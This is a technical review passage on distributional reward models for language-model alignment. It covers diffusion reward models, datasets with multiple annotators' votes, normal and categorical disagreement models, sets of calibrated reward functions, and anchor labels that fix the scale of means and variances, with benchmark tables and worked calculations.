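*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates samples of the reward instead of listing either values or probabilities. It uses the technique behind many image generators, starting with random noise and removing it in steps until a reward is left. Repeating the process from new noise gives another reward, and many repetitions trace out the distribution the network has learned, whatever its shape.

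Like QRM, it uses frozen features from FsfairX. The only part that Wang and colleagues train is a small denoising network, with 12 million parameters to the frozen model's 7.5 billion. During training, they take a known set of ratings $r_0$ and mix it with standard normal noise $\epsilon$:

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; r_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. The network sees the noisy rating, the noise level and the features of the response, and learns to predict $\epsilon$ with the smallest squared error. Knowing the noise is equivalent to knowing the original rating.

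A model trained with squared error to remove noise can preserve two camps of judges, even though squared error normally leads a model to predict an average. Suppose half the judges rate a response −1 and half rate it 1, and the noisy rating is 0.7. If noise makes up 99% of the variance, the best guess of the original rating is 0.07, because the noisy value carries almost no information about it. The best guess is 0.76 at 50% noise and almost exactly 1 at 10%. So as the model removes noise, a sample that happens to lean towards one camp moves further towards it. About half the samples end near each camp, whereas an ordinary network trained on the ratings with squared error would predict 0 every time.

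The main version was trained on 569,000 examples, using the same 19 rating attributes as ArmoRM. Most examples are rated on only a few of these attributes, so the loss ignores the missing ratings. To score a response, the model draws 32 samples of all 19 attributes and averages them.

### Diffusion from pairs

Wang and colleagues trained a second version on 273,000 comparisons. Comparisons don't provide the number that denoising needs to start from, so the researchers made up targets of 0.5 for each chosen response and −0.5 for each rejected one. A Bradley-Terry loss on the denoised rewards also pushes the chosen response's reward above the rejected one's.

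These targets largely determine the shape of the result. With unlimited data and the denoising loss alone, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons would get a distribution with 70% of its probability at 0.5 and 30% at −0.5. A response that wins half its comparisons would get two equal peaks, whether the judges were split into camps or were all indifferent. The mean would be the response's win rate minus one half, which ranks responses by their Borda count, as an ordinary reward model does. The Bradley-Terry term changes the exact values but adds no information about camps. Because the votes and the invented targets don't contain that information either, a flexible output layer can't recover it.

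### What the benchmarks compared

Wang and colleagues tested their models on five benchmarks that produce six scores. The table lists the helpfulness and harmlessness benchmark RMB separately because it strongly affects the averages.

| Reward model | Output | RMB | Average of the other five | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | One number per attribute | 64.6 | 61.9 | 62.3 |
| FsfairX | One number | 70.2 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
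| QRM | Quantiles | 61.1 | 64.7 | 64.1 |
| URM | Normal distribution | 65.7 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion, trained on ratings | Samples | 78.0 | 63.9 | 66.2 |
| Diffusion, trained on pairs | Samples | 78.2 | 63.3 | 65.8 |

The diffusion models' advantage over QRM comes entirely from RMB. URM, which assumes a normal distribution, matches them on the average of all six scores. Without RMB, URM's average is higher, though it beats them on only three of the remaining five scores and trails on two. Wang and colleagues describe their comparison with ArmoRM and QRM as matched in data and underlying model, but the QRM in their table uses Llama 3.1 and their own model uses Llama 3. ArmoRM is the closer match, and the diffusion model averages 3.9 points more than it does, despite scoring slightly lower on RewardBench v2 (65.6 against 66.5). Training data seems to matter much more than the output layer.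 Skywork-Reward-V2, which is about the same size and gives each response a single number, averages 76.9.

In a reinforcement learning test, a language model trained with the diffusion reward scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for FsfairX and 71.5 for ArmoRM. Training used only the mean of the samples, so the result shows a slightly better point estimate but does not test whether the spread is useful.

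The spread did help with deciding when to abstain. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the model skipped the 30% of pairs with the most overlap between the two distributions. An ordinary reward model can also abstain when its two rewards are close, but Wang and colleagues don't report how well that would have worked. When the model had to choose among several responses without abstaining, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved the scores by less than 0.4 points.

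### Do the samples match human ratings?

Wang and colleagues also compared their samples with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, a dataset with a 0-to-4 scale. They measured how far, on average, probability would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the human one. For helpfulness, this distance was 0.80 points for the model and 1.03 for a baseline that used the same overall distribution of ratings for every response, so the model was learning something about individual responses. For correctness, the model was also closer on this measure (0.85 versus 1.02), but the baseline was closer on the two other measures they used.

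The model produced separated groups of ratings for 63% of the responses with polarised human helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose human ratings differed by at most one point. Two peaks in the output are therefore only weak evidence that the judges were split into two groups. The comparison also omits the most informative baseline, a model that predicts a separate normal distribution for each response. Without that baseline, the better match could come from predicting which responses are good and which are divisive, and allowing distributions of any shape might add little.

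### The cost of sampling

Scoring a response takes 64 milliseconds with the diffusion model, 48 with QRM and 39 with FsfairX. Drawing 32 samples instead of one adds only about a millisecond, because the computer draws them in parallel, and it raises the RewardBench v2 score of the version trained on ratings from 56.5 to 65.6. A cautious score needs even more samples. If 1% of judges strongly object to a response, 32 samples from a perfect model have a 72% chance of including none of them, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 samples.

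The sampling settings that give the best benchmark scores also seem to distort the learned distribution. In training, Wang and colleagues sometimes hide the response from the network, so that it also learns what rewards look like in general. When scoring, they multiply the difference between the network's noise predictions with and without the response by 7. A multiplier of 1 would sample from the distribution the network learned for that response, but it lowers the RewardBench v2 score from 65.6 to 57.6. More denoising steps should follow the learned process more exactly, but at the same multiplier, going from 10 steps to 50 lowers the score to 51.3. A developer who wants to measure disagreement would therefore first have to check the sampling settings against repeated human ratings.

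## Tests against several annotators' judgements, 2024 to 2025

The 2023 experiments used artificial disagreement, which the researchers created by relabelling half the data. Testing DPL on real disagreement requires several people's votes on the same pair, but most preference datasets provide only one vote or a majority label. Zhang and colleagues first posted *Diverging Preferences* in October 2024 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They obtained the individual votes behind two existing datasets and used them to compare three distributional reward models, two normal and one categorical.

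### Two datasets with individual votes

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators, who could call a tie or rate one response slightly or significantly better. Two of the four were crowdworkers and two were screened experts, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large disagreement between the two pools on individual pairs. A reward model's input doesn't include which pool a vote came from, so the pool is a real case of hidden context. Ties made up 26% of the votes in the version that *ResponseRank* (2025) used.

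HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs of responses. Three to five annotators gave each response its own helpfulness score on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues number the scale from 1 to 5, while the dataset's creators number it from 0 to 4. To get preferences, Zhang and colleagues subtracted one response's score from the other's. They counted a gap of 1 as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

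The published version of HelpSteer2 contains much less disagreement than its annotators expressed. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) added two annotators whenever the first three disagreed strongly, then kept only the three annotations that agreed most. If the remaining helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than two points, they dropped the pair. Together with their contractor, they discarded about half of all annotations. This filtering removes careless work, but if two of five annotators dislike a response that the others love, it also removes the two dissenting opinions. Zhang and colleagues therefore went back to the individual annotations and included the pairs that the release had left out.

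They called a pair diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

### What people disagreed about

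Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
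| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Neither is wrong, and asking more annotators wouldn't settle which is better. The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects personal preference rather than annotators' mistakes. However, they relied on their own interpretations to categorize the disagreements, and three of them who labelled the same examples agreed only moderately.

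Siththaranjan and colleagues built a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness into their data. That conflict is almost absent from HelpSteer2, whose annotators were instructed to flag unsafe content. The most common cause of disagreement in both datasets is length. People's preferences about length probably vary by degree, and a normal distribution fits that kind of variation better than it fits a split into two opposing camps.

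Wang and colleagues saw more evidence of camps in HelpSteer2's individual ratings, on which they tested their diffusion model. Helpfulness ratings of the same response differ by at least two points in 43% of cases, form separated groups in 28%, and include both low and high ratings in 24%. But a few ratings can look divided by chance even when judges don't form camps. If 50% of judges chose the middle score for every response, 20% chose each neighbouring score and 5% chose each extreme, three random judges would differ by at least two points 42% of the time, leave an empty score between their ratings 24% of the time, and include scores on both sides of the middle 28% of the time. If those are the right definitions of separated groups and of low and high ratings, the reported figures are compatible with there being no camps. Detecting camps would require many more ratings per response.

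### A normal model that uses ties and strength

All three distributional models in the comparison started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The first was the 2023 mean-and-variance model. Its loss ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike.

The second was a revised normal model that predicts all five labels. It also gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, but it allows the two rewards to be correlated. The difference between the rewards then has the distribution

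$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right).$$

Fixed cut points divide this distribution into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for $A$, and anything higher is a significant preference for $A$. The cut points for $B$ mirror these. If $A$'s mean is one unit higher and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts these shares:

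| Label | Difference $r_A - r_B$ | Share if $\rho = 0$ | Share if $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ significantly better | 1.5 or more | 36% | 31% |
| $A$ slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 28% | 38% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 22% | 24% |
| $B$ slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 11% | 6% |
| $B$ significantly better | −1.5 or less | 4% | 1% |

Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted shares and the annotators' actual shares.

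With the extra labels, a single pair can reveal disagreement. When the means are equal, the 2023 loss predicts a 50/50 vote whatever the spread. The revised model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences if the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, but 13% ties and 62% significant preferences if it is 3. A single pair still can't show which of the two responses is divisive.

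The researchers set $\rho$ by multiplying the share of annotators who called the pair a tie by a constant of 0, 0.5 or 1, chosen on separate data. If two of four annotators call a tie and the constant is 1, $\rho$ is 0.5. A positive correlation lets the model predict ties without shrinking the spread of each response, as it would have to if the draws were independent. However, the share of ties is also part of what the model is trained to predict, so the model receives part of the answer during training. Ties are also an imperfect sign of shared taste. If everyone who likes jokes rates two jokes highly, everyone else rates both poorly, and all of them clearly prefer the first joke, the ratings are strongly correlated but there are no ties, so $\rho$ is 0.

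Neither normal model is strictly normal in practice, because Zhang and colleagues replaced $\Phi$ with the logistic function in training for stability. The logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8, compared with 1 for the standard normal, so a learned $\sigma$ of 1 implies more spread than the formula suggests.

### A classifier of the five scores

The third model is a categorical classifier that predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It is trained on the scores themselves, again with a loss based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whereas the 2023 categorical model learns probabilities for ten unlabelled bins from comparisons. MultiPref has no scores for individual responses, so the researchers could train the classifier only on HelpSteer2. They didn't include the 2023 model in their tests.

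### Accuracy and detection

Zhang and colleagues tested every model on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Preference accuracy is the share of annotators' choices in which the model assigns the chosen response the higher mean reward. Because annotators contradict one another, even a perfect model would score well below 100%.

The second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well a model detects divisive pairs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher divisiveness score than a randomly chosen pair that isn't divisive. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

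The researchers used a different rule to detect divisive examples for each kind of model. For models that give each response a single reward, they treated a smaller gap between the two responses' rewards as more divisive. For the normal models, they calculated $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$, chose $\lambda$ on 500 other examples, and treated lower values as more divisive. For the classifier, they used the joint probability of the two extreme scores, 1 and 5.

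| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression on scores, combined labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression on scores, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Normal, 2023 version | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
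| Normal, revised | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The single-reward models can't detect division by treating small gaps as divisive, probably because a small gap can also mean that annotators agree on a tie. A regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores gave an average gap of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were sharply divided, and 0.86 when most called a tie. On MultiPref, treating large gaps as divisive would have worked better, giving the Bradley-Terry model trained on all labels an AUROC of 0.562, slightly above the 2023 normal model's 0.549. This reversed rule was chosen after seeing the results, but the comparison shows that the 2023 model's spread added little on MultiPref.

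The 2023 model's accuracy is surprisingly poor, given that it was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model in the original experiments. Fang and colleagues also found the plain normal model comparable to Bradley-Terry on four datasets, including these two, before adding the extra labels their method relies on. Something in Zhang and colleagues' training set-up therefore probably lowered the 2023 model's accuracy, although the same learning rate worked for Bradley-Terry. If so, the model's AUROC here is a poor guide to how well the 2023 loss can perform.

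The revised model matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy. It detected disagreement among annotators better than the 2023 model did, by 0.066 on MultiPref but only 0.009 on HelpSteer2. The revision changed the labels, the loss and the correlation together, so it is unclear which change helped.

Even the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.648, is weak. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs are divisive, and the detector's scores for divisive and other pairs follow normal curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags a fifth of the other pairs, or 170, would catch 57 of the divisive ones.

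### Does the classifier's lead favour categories?

On HelpSteer2, the classifier's AUROC is 0.066 higher than the revised normal model's, but the two models learned from different information. Suppose one annotator scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 2 and 1. Both slightly prefer the first response, so the normal model's training data show complete agreement. The classifier's training data show that one annotator thinks the first response is excellent and the other thinks it is poor. This difference in data could explain the classifier's entire lead, so the result doesn't establish that the categorical form is better. A fair test would train a normal model on the classifier's scores, or the 2023 categorical model on the normal model's pairs.

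*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) compared models trained on the same ratings of how offensive, hateful or toxic a text is. A model that predicted the variance of the ratings directly was more accurate than models that predicted the full distribution first. For offensiveness, its mean squared error was 0.195, compared with 0.251 for a model trained with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Zhang and colleagues' classifier was. The task is different from judging chatbot responses, but the result suggests that categories aren't necessary for predicting how much people disagree.

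The comparison is also uneven because the models use different detection rules. The rule for the normal models combines the gap between the means with both spreads, while the classifier's rule checks only for extreme scores. Applying a different rule to the same trained models could change their ranking.

The test set is also small. If the targets are the 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs with sharp conflicts, the set contains about 75 of them, and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.58 to 0.72 for the classifier and 0.51 to 0.65 for the revised normal model. Because both models scored the same pairs, the difference between them is somewhat more certain than these intervals suggest, but it could still be due to chance. The classifier was also 2.5 percentage points less accurate at predicting preferences, a difference that is also uncertain because the test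 set is small.

The researchers used the classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests. They applied it to responses from five leading language models and read the 50 prompts with the most divisive responses. In 21 of them, the conflict was between complying and refusing, and in eight the request was ambiguous. The grader always preferred the response that complied. Without a random sample of prompts for comparison, it's unclear how much the classifier improved the search.

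Later studies reused these datasets but didn't repeat the three-way comparison. Fang and colleagues trained normal and Bradley-Terry models but no categorical one, while Wang and colleagues compared their diffusion model's distributions only with simple baselines. Few other datasets would suit the comparison. *Whose Gold?* notes that preference datasets rarely include separate labels from several annotators for each item.

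### Sets of reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with several complete reward functions instead of a distribution for each response. Each function $r_j$ scores every response and has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights sum to one. The predicted share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$ is the total weight of the functions that rank $a$ higher:

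$$\hat p(a, b) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\left[r_j(a) > r_j(b)\right],$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The set is perfectly calibrated if this prediction equals the true share for every pair. Otherwise, its error is the average squared difference between the two.

This avoids the problem of independent draws, because the same function scores both responses, just as one person judges both. In the earlier example with two jokes and two plain answers, no independent distributions could reproduce the votes, but two equally weighted reward functions, one for people who like jokes and one for people who don't, reproduce them exactly.

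The set doesn't need a function for every annotator. If $k$ functions come from randomly chosen annotators and have equal weights, the expected squared error on a pair is $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the true share. With 25 functions it is at most 0.01, which means a typical error of up to 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows in inverse proportion to the error a developer will accept, and that removing functions that differ greatly from most annotators' judgements reduces calibration only slightly.

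Finding a good set is harder because nobody observes an annotator's whole reward function. Even with one prompt and exact vote shares for every pair, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The researchers therefore build the set one function at a time. They train the first on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, then readjust all the weights.

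One study used Llama 3 8B to build sets of eight reward functions on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets. On each dataset, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single function, and improvement levelled off at about six. But the single function was required to predict a unanimous vote on every pair. When 60% of annotators prefer one response, it predicts 100%, for a squared error of 0.16. Predicting 50% would give an error of 0.01.

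On average, predicting 50% for every pair beats the best single function by 0.75 minus the average share of annotators in the majority. That share is 63% in MultiPref, so predicting 50% does better by 0.12. Two equally weighted functions with opposite rankings would make the same prediction without using any information about people's preferences. Beating the single function on MultiPref is therefore weak evidence that the method works. On HelpSteer2, where the share is 74%, the two baselines are almost equal. The best evidence comes from a set of Reddit summaries with an 84% share, where predicting 50% would do worse than the single function by 0.09. A comparison with the vote shares that a DPL model predicts would be more informative on all four datasets.

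The functions in each set ranked new responses differently from one another, but this doesn't mean each function matches a real group of people. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses $a, b, c$ and the other half rank them $c, b, a$. Every pair then splits 50/50. The pairs would split the same way if half ranked them $a, c, b$ and half $b, c, a$, even though half the annotators would then put $b$ first instead of none. Halpern and colleagues accept that votes on pairs can't distinguish such populations, and aim only for a set that predicts the votes.

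Calibration also depends only on how each function ranks the responses. Multiplying one function's rewards by ten would change none of the predicted votes but could greatly change the variance of a response's rewards across the set. A developer therefore can't use that variance, or a 0.01-quantile, to measure how strongly people object. The developer can still use the set for simpler measures, such as the share of functions that rank a response below a refusal.

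## Which means and variances comparisons can determine, 2025 to 2026

A vote records which response a judge prefers but not by how much, so different opinions can produce the same votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that this limits every method of learning from comparisons. Since 2025, researchers have studied what remains undetermined when utilities are assumed to be normally distributed, and what extra data would determine it.

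### The same votes from opposite averages

The theorem shows that any method that always produces the same rewards from the same data fails to rank responses by their average utility for some population of judges, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. The proof uses only two responses and two populations. Response $a$ has utility 0 for every judge.

| | Value of $b$ to half the judges | Value of $b$ to the other half | Average value of $b$ |
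|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 |

In both populations, half the judges prefer $b$ and half prefer $a$, so the method must give the same answer for both. But $b$ is better on average in the first population and worse in the second. A mean-and-variance model would result in a tie, which is wrong for both.

A third response, $c$, could separate the two populations, but only if the developer already knew its value, which comparisons alone can't determine. Suppose $c$ is worth 2 to everyone. Then half the judges in the first population prefer $b$ to $c$, and none in the second do. But if the second population valued $c$ at 0.5 instead of 2, every vote would again match the first population's.

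### Shift and scale in the normal model

Assuming normal distributions rules out most of these alternatives, but not all. Fang and colleagues point out that adding a constant $k$ to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by a positive factor $c$, leaves each predicted vote unchanged:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(c\mu_a + k) - (c\mu_b + k)}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_a^2 + c^2\sigma_b^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,m}{c\,s}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

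where $m$ is the original gap between the two means and $s$ is the original standard deviation of the difference between the two draws.

For example, a response with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 beats one with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 in 67% of comparisons. If we multiply all four numbers by 10 and add 5 to the means, the first response has mean 15 and standard deviation 10, the second has mean 5 and standard deviation 20, and the prediction is still 67%. In a Bradley-Terry model, we can also add a constant to every reward without changing the predictions, but we can't rescale the rewards, because the size of the noise is fixed.

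If the same constant and factor applied to the whole dataset, they would not change $r^2$ or the order of responses by mean, variance or 0.01-quantile.

Even after we fix the zero and the unit, one prompt rarely has enough responses to determine their variances. With $n$ responses there are $n(n-1)/2$ vote shares and $2n-2$ unknowns, so determining all the unknowns takes at least four responses. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 ask annotators to compare only two responses per prompt, which gives one vote share for two unknowns. The model has to estimate what that vote share leaves undetermined from what it learned on other prompts.

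### A separate scale for every prompt

Fang and colleagues state their result for a single constant and a single factor, but annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the algebra above also works with a different constant and factor for each prompt $x$. Replacing $\mu(x,y)$ with $c(x)\mu(x,y) + k(x)$ and $\sigma(x,y)$ with $c(x)\sigma(x,y)$ changes no predicted vote, for any $k(x)$ and any positive $c(x)$.

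Suppose a dataset contains one question about tax and one request for a joke, with two responses to each. The two fits below predict the same votes.

| | Tax: means | Tax: standard deviation of each | Joke: means | Joke: standard deviation of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 2 |
| Second fit | 8 and 0 | 4 | 1 and 0 | 2 |
| Votes for the better response, both fits | 92% | | 64% | |

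A developer who sorted responses by variance would start with the jokes under the first fit but with the tax answers under the second. The votes determine only the ratio of the spread to the gap between two responses.

The constants can also inflate $r^2$, as they may have done in the 2023 experiments. In this example, $r^2$ is 0.11 in the first fit and 0.92 if we add 10 to both joke means.

Training a network does produce particular values, because one set of parameters produces the rewards for all prompts. But when several fits predict the votes equally well, the one training reaches depends on the network's starting weights and how it generalises. There is no reason to expect that fit to reflect how much people disagree. Comparing variances across prompts therefore requires either an assumption that relates the prompts' scales to each other or data that places responses on a common scale.

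Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt, by mean or by a low quantile, gives the same winner whatever the constant and factor. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the factor, because its penalty for moving away from the starting model has the same weight for every prompt. With that weight set to 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the relative probability of the better response by 2.7, while a gap of 8 multiplies it by nearly 3,000. Training would therefore change the tax answers far more under the second fit than under the first.

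### Fixing the scale by assumption

Fang and colleagues cite two earlier discussions of the problem, including Evan Frick's 2025 Berkeley master's thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*. They say that Frick discusses the problem briefly and finds that a normal reward model performs about as well as Bradley-Terry.

The other concerns a related model in which the scale belongs to the annotator instead of the response. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep Bradley-Terry's fixed noise but multiply the reward gap by a number $s(z)$ that depends on the annotator's traits $z$:

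$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(s(z)\,(r_a - r_b)\big).$$

When the rewards of two responses differ by 1, an annotator with $s = 2$ picks the better response 88% of the time and one with $s = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. Doubling every annotator's $s$ and halving every reward would leave the votes unchanged. To remove this ambiguity, the researchers fix part of the formula for $s$ in advance. In their experiment, they set one trait's weight to 1 and estimated the others.

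They also assume that the reward's features vary enough between two responses to the same prompt. This excludes features that depend only on the prompt, which would let each prompt have its own constant. The mathematics relies on this assumption, but a language model's internal features probably contain information about the prompt alone.

In 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, annotators aged 55 to 64 had a scale 0.28 higher than their baseline group's, and annotators somewhat familiar with language models had a scale 0.20 higher than theirs. Both differences are in units defined by the fixed weight, so fixing it at 2 would double them. Liu and colleagues interpret a higher scale as greater rationality, but their model uses the same ranking of responses for everyone, so a group with different tastes would look less rational.

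Their method also gives confidence intervals for rewards. In one example, two film reviews have rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183, so the data can't show which is better. Unlike the spread in DPL, these intervals measure estimation error and shrink as comparisons accumulate. To choose more cautiously, the researchers selected responses by the lower end of the interval instead of the estimate, and another reward model scored these selections higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. For ordinary best-of-N selection, which picks the top-scoring of $N$ candidates, the gain was about 1% to 2%.

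### Two thresholds

In May 2026, Fang and colleagues published a remedy that adds data on single responses. Each response in an extra dataset gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether its utility reaches a low threshold $\tau_1$ and one for whether it reaches a high threshold $\tau_2$. The researchers call these anchors. Since any response that reaches the high threshold also reaches the low one, the two labels together classify each response as bad, middling or good.

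If the utility is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of reaching threshold $k$ is

$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \tau_k}{\sigma}\right).$$

Let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. This turns the two probabilities into two linear equations, $\mu - \tau_1 = \sigma z_1$ and $\mu - \tau_2 = \sigma z_2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

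Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response reaches them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Then $z_1 = 1.28$ and $z_2 = -0.52$, so the standard deviation is $2/1.81 = 1.11$ and the mean is $-1 + 1.11 \times 1.28 = 0.42$. The low threshold alone would not determine the mean and standard deviation, because a mean of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.56 with a standard deviation of 2 both give a 0.9 probability of reaching it.

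Having both labels makes it easy to distinguish a middling response from a divisive one with the same mean. If 98% of judgements put a response above −1 and 2% put it above 1, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.49. If the shares are 70% and 30%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 1.91. Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, they remove the separate constants and factors for each prompt as well as the overall ones.

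The formula is least reliable for very good and very bad responses. A response whose reward has mean 3 and standard deviation 1 reaches the low threshold with probability 99.997% and the high one with probability 97.7%. If the model estimates the first probability as 99.9%, an error of about a tenth of a percentage point, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.8 and a mean of 4.7. Fang and colleagues note that extreme thresholds carry less information for this reason. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards high-scoring responses, for which almost every label would be "good".

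Two thresholds also aren't enough to test whether the distribution is normal, since some normal distribution fits any two different probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose 45% of judges value a response at −2, 10% at 0 and 45% at 2. The true standard deviation is 1.9, but the shares above the thresholds are 55% and 45%, so the formula gives 8.0. Without the middle 10%, the shares would be equal and the formula would divide by zero. A third threshold would at least reveal that a normal distribution doesn't fit.

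### The joint loss and its guarantee

In practice nobody knows the probabilities for each response, so the model learns them from labels on many responses. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{votes}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchors}}.$$

The first term is the usual normal loss, but it uses the share of annotators who chose each response instead of a single winner. The second term, the anchor loss, is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the observed label. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the model's probabilities are 0.1 for "bad", 0.6 for "middling" and 0.3 for "good", so the anchor loss for those labels is 2.30, 0.51 and 1.20 respectively. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.1 when they trained language models.

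The estimated means and standard deviations provably approach the true ones as both datasets grow. The size of the smaller dataset limits the rate, which is the best possible for a problem this general. The proof relies on the anchor labels alone to identify the means and standard deviations. The proof requires only that the votes don't favour a wrong answer.

Even at the best possible rate, error falls very slowly as data grows when there are many features. With ten features and functions of moderate smoothness (an index of 2), halving the error would take 128 times as much data. A language model has thousands of features, so the guarantee is almost uninformative for datasets of realistic size. It also assumes that the features are fixed, whereas in the experiments they were trained. The result is better understood as a proof that the labels contain the missing information than as a guarantee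 of accuracy.

The method worked in a simulation where its assumptions held. Each prompt and each response was ten random numbers, and the true standard deviations lay between 0.01 and 3. The researchers trained small networks on 10,000 examples, with a few simulated votes per comparison, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The anchored model recovered both the means and the standard deviations better than the plain normal model did, even when 40% of the anchor labels were wrong. The anchor labels came from random draws of the true utility, so their frequencies contained the spread that the model was supposed to learn.

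### Results on four datasets

For the main experiments, Fang and colleagues used four datasets, which after processing contained roughly 8,000 comparisons from MultiPref, 9,000 from HelpSteer2, 20,000 from its successor HelpSteer3, and 40,000 from PersonalLLM, which uses ten reward models in place of annotators. They discarded every pair with a tied vote, which removed some of the clearest cases of disagreement.

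None of the datasets had anchor labels in the required form, so the researchers generated them automatically. One set came from the scores of a Skywork reward model. Two more came from the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rated six qualities of each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers combined those ratings into a weighted sum. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, so a quarter of responses counted as bad, half as middling and a quarter as good.

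The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for Llama 3 models of three sizes.

| Training data | Parameters | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Plain normal | Anchors from Skywork | Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref | 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
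| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

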